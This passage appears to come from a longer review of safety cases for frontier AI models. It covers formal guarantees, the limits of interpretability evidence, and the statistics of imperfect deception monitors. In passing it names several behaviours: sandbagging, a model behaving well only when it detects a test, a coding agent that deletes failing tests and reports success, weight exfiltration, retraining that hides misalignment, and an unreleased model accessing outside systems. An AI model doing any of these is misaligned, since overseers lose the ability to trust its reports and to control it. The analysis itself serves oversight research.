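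The argument rests on test scores and doesn't depend on what any internal state represents, so it would stand without interpretability. It does depend on the scores reflecting what the model can do, and interpretability could help if researchers suspected that a model was deliberately doing badly. Researchers also have to make the argument again for each more capable model, and it fails once a model passes the tests.

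Barrett led an external review of this case, published in April 2026, and later used the case in a trial with other researchers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which they imagined a robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people. They concluded that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which it could build into its own safety case, but that developers do not currently provide them.

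They also recommend that decision-makers look for the simplifications in a safety case and judge whether each is true enough for the decision. This would be a useful test for interpretability evidence. For example, the label "deception" may be accurate enough for choosing which transcripts to read but too loose for a rule on whether to withdraw a model.

### Decisions to pause or change training

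In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company described its new approach in "Managing frontier AI risk", published that November. It has introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Its other new measures include training without live internet access and a system that can quickly halt a model's output. These measures limit what a model can do, so they don't depend on anyone being able to interpret its internal states.

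OpenAI made its changes after models gained access they should not have had. eWeek reported that when the company announced the rewrite in August, it had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test. People could see what the model had done without interpreting its activations.

Anthropic has also changed its training in response to problems found during safety assessments. METR's questions during its review of the pilot report exposed misunderstandings within Anthropic about whether training had put pressure on the models' written reasoning. This helped speed up changes meant to make later models' reasoning more faithful. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic reviewed the tasks it planned to use and fixed many faults, including some that might have rewarded cheating. In both cases, people found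 the problem by examining the training process, not the model's activations.

Interpretability came closer to influencing a training decision when NLA descriptions led researchers to the faulty training data behind Opus 4.6's replies in Russian. A developer could decide to remove such data without having to trust the descriptions.

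## Should a safety case rest only on verified claims?

Developers have relied little on interpretability in their published safety assessments, so they have not had to decide how well verified an explanation must be before it can support releasing a model. Some researchers want proof, or something close to it. Others doubt that any method will be that reliable for a very capable model, and would combine several imperfect kinds of evidence instead.

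### Guarantees instead of tests

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing can find faults but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Drawing any conclusion from tests also requires assuming that the test inputs resemble those in use. This assumption is weakest for deception, because a deceptive system may look for signs of a test and behave well only when it finds them.

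They propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee, which requires three things:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary tests near the bottom. At level 8, the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has covered. At level 9, it proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. A check that swaps Texas for California on one prompt would rank far lower.

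With a guarantee of this kind, a safety case would not need any explanation of the AI system or its internal states. If someone proves that an action is acceptable, it doesn't matter why the system chose it.

The programme is less absolute than its name suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a safety case to use empirical arguments as well as theoretical ones. When a critic took the programme to promise a failure rate of zero, Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can include probabilities of harm. Under such a specification, a proof that the chance of harm is at most 1 percent would be enough.

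Šekrst and Geld want the standard of evidence to rise with the harm that acting on a wrong explanation could do, so they ask for intervention tests in audits but not in exploratory work. They also require an independent check, meaning one that could refute the explanation and that the explanation could not have been trained to pass. Reconstruction is not independent because the verbaliser was trained on it. A wrong explanation could do the most harm when it supports releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe, so their rule would exclude untested explanations there. But it would allow a claim that had passed an intervention test, which falls well short of a guarantee.

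### A proof about a model of the world

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, points out that its proofs are about a simplified description of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers could guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the lander would reach the ground safely or that no transistor would fail.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the programme, answers that the world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. If the model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it is right whether the temperature turns out to be 12 or 48. A proof that the system is safe at every temperature below 50 then applies to the actual temperature. Engineers can also monitor the temperature and switch to a simpler backup system if the reading goes above 50.

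Such monitoring checks whether the world model still holds, which matters because the guarantee depends on it. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objected that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The objection misses this dependence, but it does show that even a safety case built on proofs contains at least one important claim that nobody has proved, namely that the world model holds.

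Small doubts about that claim add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.001, this is 99 percent for 10 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. Defenders of the programme therefore suggest giving guarantees for short periods and verifying the system again before each new period. ε has to come from observation, so its accuracy depends on the same kind of evidence as other empirical claims.

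### Specifying "not deceptive"

The specification is a harder problem than the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. To prove this, we would need a world model detailed enough to predict how the advice will affect people's lives. We could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but then we would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. We would need the same to prove that it never lies. The specification therefore needs the explanations that the programme seemed to make unnecessary.

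Suppose researchers have a linear probe for belief, where w·h + b is meant to be positive when the model represents a statement as true. They could then write the specification "for every prompt in this set, whenever the model asserts a statement, w·h + b is positive", and a verifier might be able to prove it for a small network. But the proof would only establish the sign of w·h + b. Researchers would still have to use the usual tests of concept vectors to find out whether the probe's direction in activation space tracks what the model believes or only what people commonly say.

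This specification also misses some deception. If a coding agent deletes failing tests and then reports that all remaining tests pass, the report is true and the agent represents it as true. Nobody has yet written a formal statement of "not deceptive" that covers such cases and that a verifier could check on a large language model.

An imperfect specification becomes more dangerous when developers train a model to satisfy it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. A model that has to keep the probe positive may learn to mislead people with true statements.

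Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by specifying effects instead of motives. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine would not make a forbidden sequence, whether the AI system that ordered it was deceptive, mistaken or following instructions. A similar specification could forbid a model from copying its own weights out of the company's network.

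Effects are much harder to specify when the harm does not involve a distinct forbidden act. If a model deliberately does slightly worse safety research than it could, the specification would have to define how good the research should have been. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. The temperature trick does not help much here. A world model that allowed for every possible human reaction would never be wrong, but almost no sentence the system could output would count as safe.

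### What cheap proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees were very expensive even for simple properties of software, because they took so much expert labour. They expected AI to take over much of this work, as it now has in mathematics. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result about the building blocks of symmetry. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, in 24 days. Udinmwen's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026) reports that Claude had earlier produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

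Nobody could read all 43 million lines of the proof, but Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, checked every logical step. People therefore have to trust the checker rather than read the proof, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines.

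The project also supports the demand for proofs because it turned up 34 noteworthy places where the proof had to depart from the published record, including a problem in an argument for one of the major theorems. Mathematicians had relied on this record for decades. A safety case that a few reviewers read over a few weeks is likely to contain gaps too.

But mathematicians already had an exact statement of the theorem and a long proof to follow. Researchers have neither for the claim "this model is not deceptive". Many claims about every possible prompt are probably false for current models, so no amount of labour could prove them. Researchers could try to prove that a model behaves well on nearly all typical prompts, but they would then need a formal description of those prompts.

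Compact proofs are also difficult to extend to large networks. In the proofs for small transformers, worst-case errors multiplied from step to step until some of the bounds were useless. AI agents would not tighten these bounds by writing the same proofs faster. They could help by doing interpretability research to find structure in the network that people had missed, for instance in the matrices that Gross and colleagues could not summarise.

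Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI can also help with specifications, by proposing them, criticising them and looking for cases in which two of them disagree. For example, one definition of deception might forbid a model to assert what it represents as false, and another might forbid it to cause beliefs that it represents as false. An AI system could come up with the example of the coding agent that deletes failing tests, which violates only the second definition. People would still have to decide which definition they wanted.

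In the near term, proofs that are easy to produce will probably help most with software that already has a precise specification, such as the code that isolates a model, limits its permissions or shuts it down. A developer could then prove claims about containment and still have only empirical evidence about the model's motives.

### The case for imperfect evidence

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic co-founder Amodei also distrusts outward behaviour as evidence about deception, and compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs about what a system does, but Amodei wants to look inside it with "a true 'MRI for AI'", and would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

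One reply is that this holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, which also misses things. Sparse autoencoders leave out part of each activation, and the labels for their features are approximate. Nobody can rule out a deceptive circuit without knowing what the unexplained part of a model does, even if that part is only 1 percent of the model. On this view, no known method will give very high confidence about a system much more capable than people. A safety case that admitted only highly reliable evidence would contain no evidence about such a system's motives, so developers should collect whatever imperfect evidence they can.

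Much of the disagreement is about what happens if no evidence is good enough. Dalrymple and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer once a system is dangerous enough, so a developer without a guarantee should not release it. Defenders of imperfect evidence often expect companies to build and release such systems anyway, so a monitor that catches some of the misaligned ones is better than none. They also point out that a method can be useful for the next few generations of models even if it eventually fails.

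Combining imperfect methods helps most when they fail in different cases. Suppose a behavioural audit and an interpretability tool each miss 40 percent of misaligned models. Only 16 percent will escape both if the misses are unrelated, but 40 percent will if both methods miss the same models. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to a car that detects objects with several kinds of sensor. Using both methods also produces more false alarms. If each flags 5 percent of aligned models, and these errors are unrelated, nearly 10 percent will be flagged by at least one.

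There is some reason to expect the audit and the tool to miss different models, since a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour more easily than its activations. But researchers usually test both methods on the same kinds of model organism, and both may miss a kind of misalignment that nobody has thought to plant. A safety case that relies on their misses being independent should therefore include evidence that they are. For example, researchers could check whether the audit and the tool miss the same model organisms.

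### True enough for the decision

Safety engineers in other industries have never required every claim to be proved. Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the field accepts qualitative arguments, and they expect formal proofs to struggle with general-purpose neural networks. British practice is to make each risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Someone then has to take responsibility for the risk that remains.

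Feakins and colleagues still find AI safety cases too weak, because many argue that a model is safe on the grounds that tests just before release found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests are only one part of the argument for their safety. They sketch a safety case about deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developer's goals) that includes controls during development, at release and afterwards. An unverified explanation could contribute to such a case without being the only evidence of safety.

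The British rule is harder to apply to AI, because nobody has good figures for how much a given safeguard reduces the risk of deception. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite. They think the rule helps, because a company may release a system once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. But if the possible loss is infinite, no precaution that reduces its probability is disproportionate, so the rule would never allow a release. To apply the rule, somebody has to put a finite value on the loss or decide what probability is low enough to ignore.

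Barrett and colleagues would ask of every safety case whether each simplification in it is true enough for the decision. One such simplification could be that a belief is a direction in activation space. The world model behind a formal guarantee probably contains others, so a rule that allowed only proved claims would exclude that guarantee too.

The answer depends on who is deciding. In a trial by Barrett and colleagues, an imaginary robotics company wanted losses from harmful code to stay below $10 million. The company hoped to build on Google DeepMind's safety case, but that case was about severe harm, which Barrett and colleagues took to mean more than $1 billion. A model could meet DeepMind's standard and still be much too risky for the company.

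When the team could not make a convincing case for deploying the AI agent, they considered whether to invest in better controls and more evidence instead. A mistake in that decision would be much less serious, so weaker evidence was enough. The trial took 12 weeks and produced little real evidence about the controls. It showed that people can apply the method, but not that they make safer decisions with it.

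### Evidence that counts only against safety

A possible compromise is to let unverified explanations count as evidence against a model's safety but not for it. A false alarm wastes some of the developer's time on an investigation, whereas false reassurance could lead to a catastrophe. The rule also guards against a regulator reading the absence of a suspicious description as proof of innocence, which Šekrst and Geld warn may happen.

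As a rule about what to believe, however, the compromise is inconsistent. If a flag from the tool makes misalignment more likely, the absence of a flag has to make it less likely. Let p be the probability of misalignment before using the tool, d the share of misaligned models that it flags, and f the share of aligned models that it flags. Then

P(misaligned | flag) = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

P(misaligned | no flag) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

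Suppose that p is 10 percent, d is 60 percent and f is 5 percent. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are misaligned and the tool flags 60 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 aligned models. Of the 105 flagged models, 60 are misaligned, or 57 percent. Of the 895 models without a flag, 40 are misaligned, or 4.5 percent. Someone who ignored the absence of a flag would still put the probability that such a model is misaligned at 10 percent, more than twice as high.

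These results also depend on p, which is often little more than a guess. If 1 percent of models were misaligned, a flag would raise the probability that a model is misaligned to just 11 percent.

### When the rates come from model organisms

The calculation assumes that d and f are correct for the model in question. Researchers can measure d only on models they know to be misaligned, and nearly all of those are model organisms. Even for models similar to those tested, a small sample leaves d very uncertain. If the 60 percent came from catching 6 out of 10 model organisms, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 26 to 88 percent, and the probability of misalignment after silence could be anywhere from 1.4 to 8 percent.

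A confidence interval does not account for the possibility that real misaligned models differ from the laboratory ones. A model that became misaligned by itself may represent its goals in a way that the tool has never encountered, which would lower d. Aligned models in ordinary use may also trigger the tool more often than those in the laboratory. METR's monitor, for instance, raised many more false alarms on new and more varied prompts. The table keeps p at 10 percent and changes the other two rates.

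| Misaligned models flagged (d) | Aligned models flagged (f) | Probability after a flag | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 18% | 9.5% |
| 60% | 20% | 25% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 20% | 5.3% | 11% |

In the second row, the absence of a flag has become almost useless as evidence. In the last row, the tool flags aligned models more often than misaligned ones, so a flag is mildly reassuring and the absence of one is a bad sign. A developer who knew only the laboratory rates would draw the opposite conclusion from each result.

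The value of silence depends mainly on d, the rate that is hardest for researchers to measure on realistic cases. The value of a flag depends on d too, but a flag can also lead investigators to a transcript or an internal state that they can examine by other means, as the descriptions mentioning Russian led to faulty training data, while silence gives them nowhere to look. This is a better reason to treat flags and silence differently than the argument from costs. It supports investigating every flag, whatever probability the formula gives, and giving silence little weight until researchers have measured d on cases like the one that worries them.

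Even so, the compromise can go wrong if developers respond to flags by retraining. Suppose the developer in the first example retrains every flagged model until the tool no longer flags it. Retraining removes the misalignment in 30 of the 60 flagged misaligned models and only hides it in the other 30. All 1,000 models now pass, but 70 are misaligned. The probability that an unflagged model is misaligned is now 7 percent instead of 4.5, even though the tool is the same. A safety case should therefore report how often the developer used the tool during training and how they responded to each flag.

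### Recording error and scope

Regulators often ask for explanations without asking how wrong they are. *The Explainability Trilemma* points to the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Joint guidance from American, Canadian and British medical regulators asks manufacturers to explain how a model reaches its outputs, but only "when this information is available and easily understood". Neither sets out how to handle an explanation's errors. By Rao's theorem, an explanation that stands in for a whole complex model must be wrong on some input, so a record of such an explanation is incomplete if it lists no errors.

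The essay proposes that a safety case should record four things about any explanation it uses:

- how much error the developer has accepted
- which inputs the explanation is supposed to be right about
- how the developer will notice if the inputs change, and what will happen then
- what part the explanation plays in the decision

The last item determines how much error is tolerable. A saliency map that investigators examine after an accident can be less accurate than one a doctor uses during treatment.

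Barrett and colleagues add a register of what the decision-maker does not understand. For each item, the decision-maker records how well they understand it and whether the decision depends on it. They can leave a gap if the decision doesn't depend on it. Otherwise, they have to fill the gap, explain why they trust someone else's understanding, or not make the decision. A manager who doesn't know how a sparse autoencoder works may be able to rely on a specialist. The manager can't do that if no specialist knows whether a "deception" feature is active during real deception.

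The table shows what an entry might contain for an invented tool that looks for concealed failures in a coding agent's work.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim, as tested | When we suppressed this direction, the agent reported failed tests more often. |
| Comparison | Suppressing random directions of the same size had no clear effect. |
| Measured error | The tool missed 4 of 10 model organisms and flagged 5% of honest runs. |
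| Inputs tested | Python and C tasks that take less than an hour |
| Inputs not tested | Longer tasks, other languages and work with other agents |
| Use of the tool in training | None |
| Role in the decision | Choosing which transcripts people read, not supporting release |
| Still untested | Whether the agent intends to mislead anyone |
| When to measure again | After any further training, or if users start giving the agent other kinds of task |

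Feakins and colleagues would keep such a record up to date from the start of development until the system is retired.
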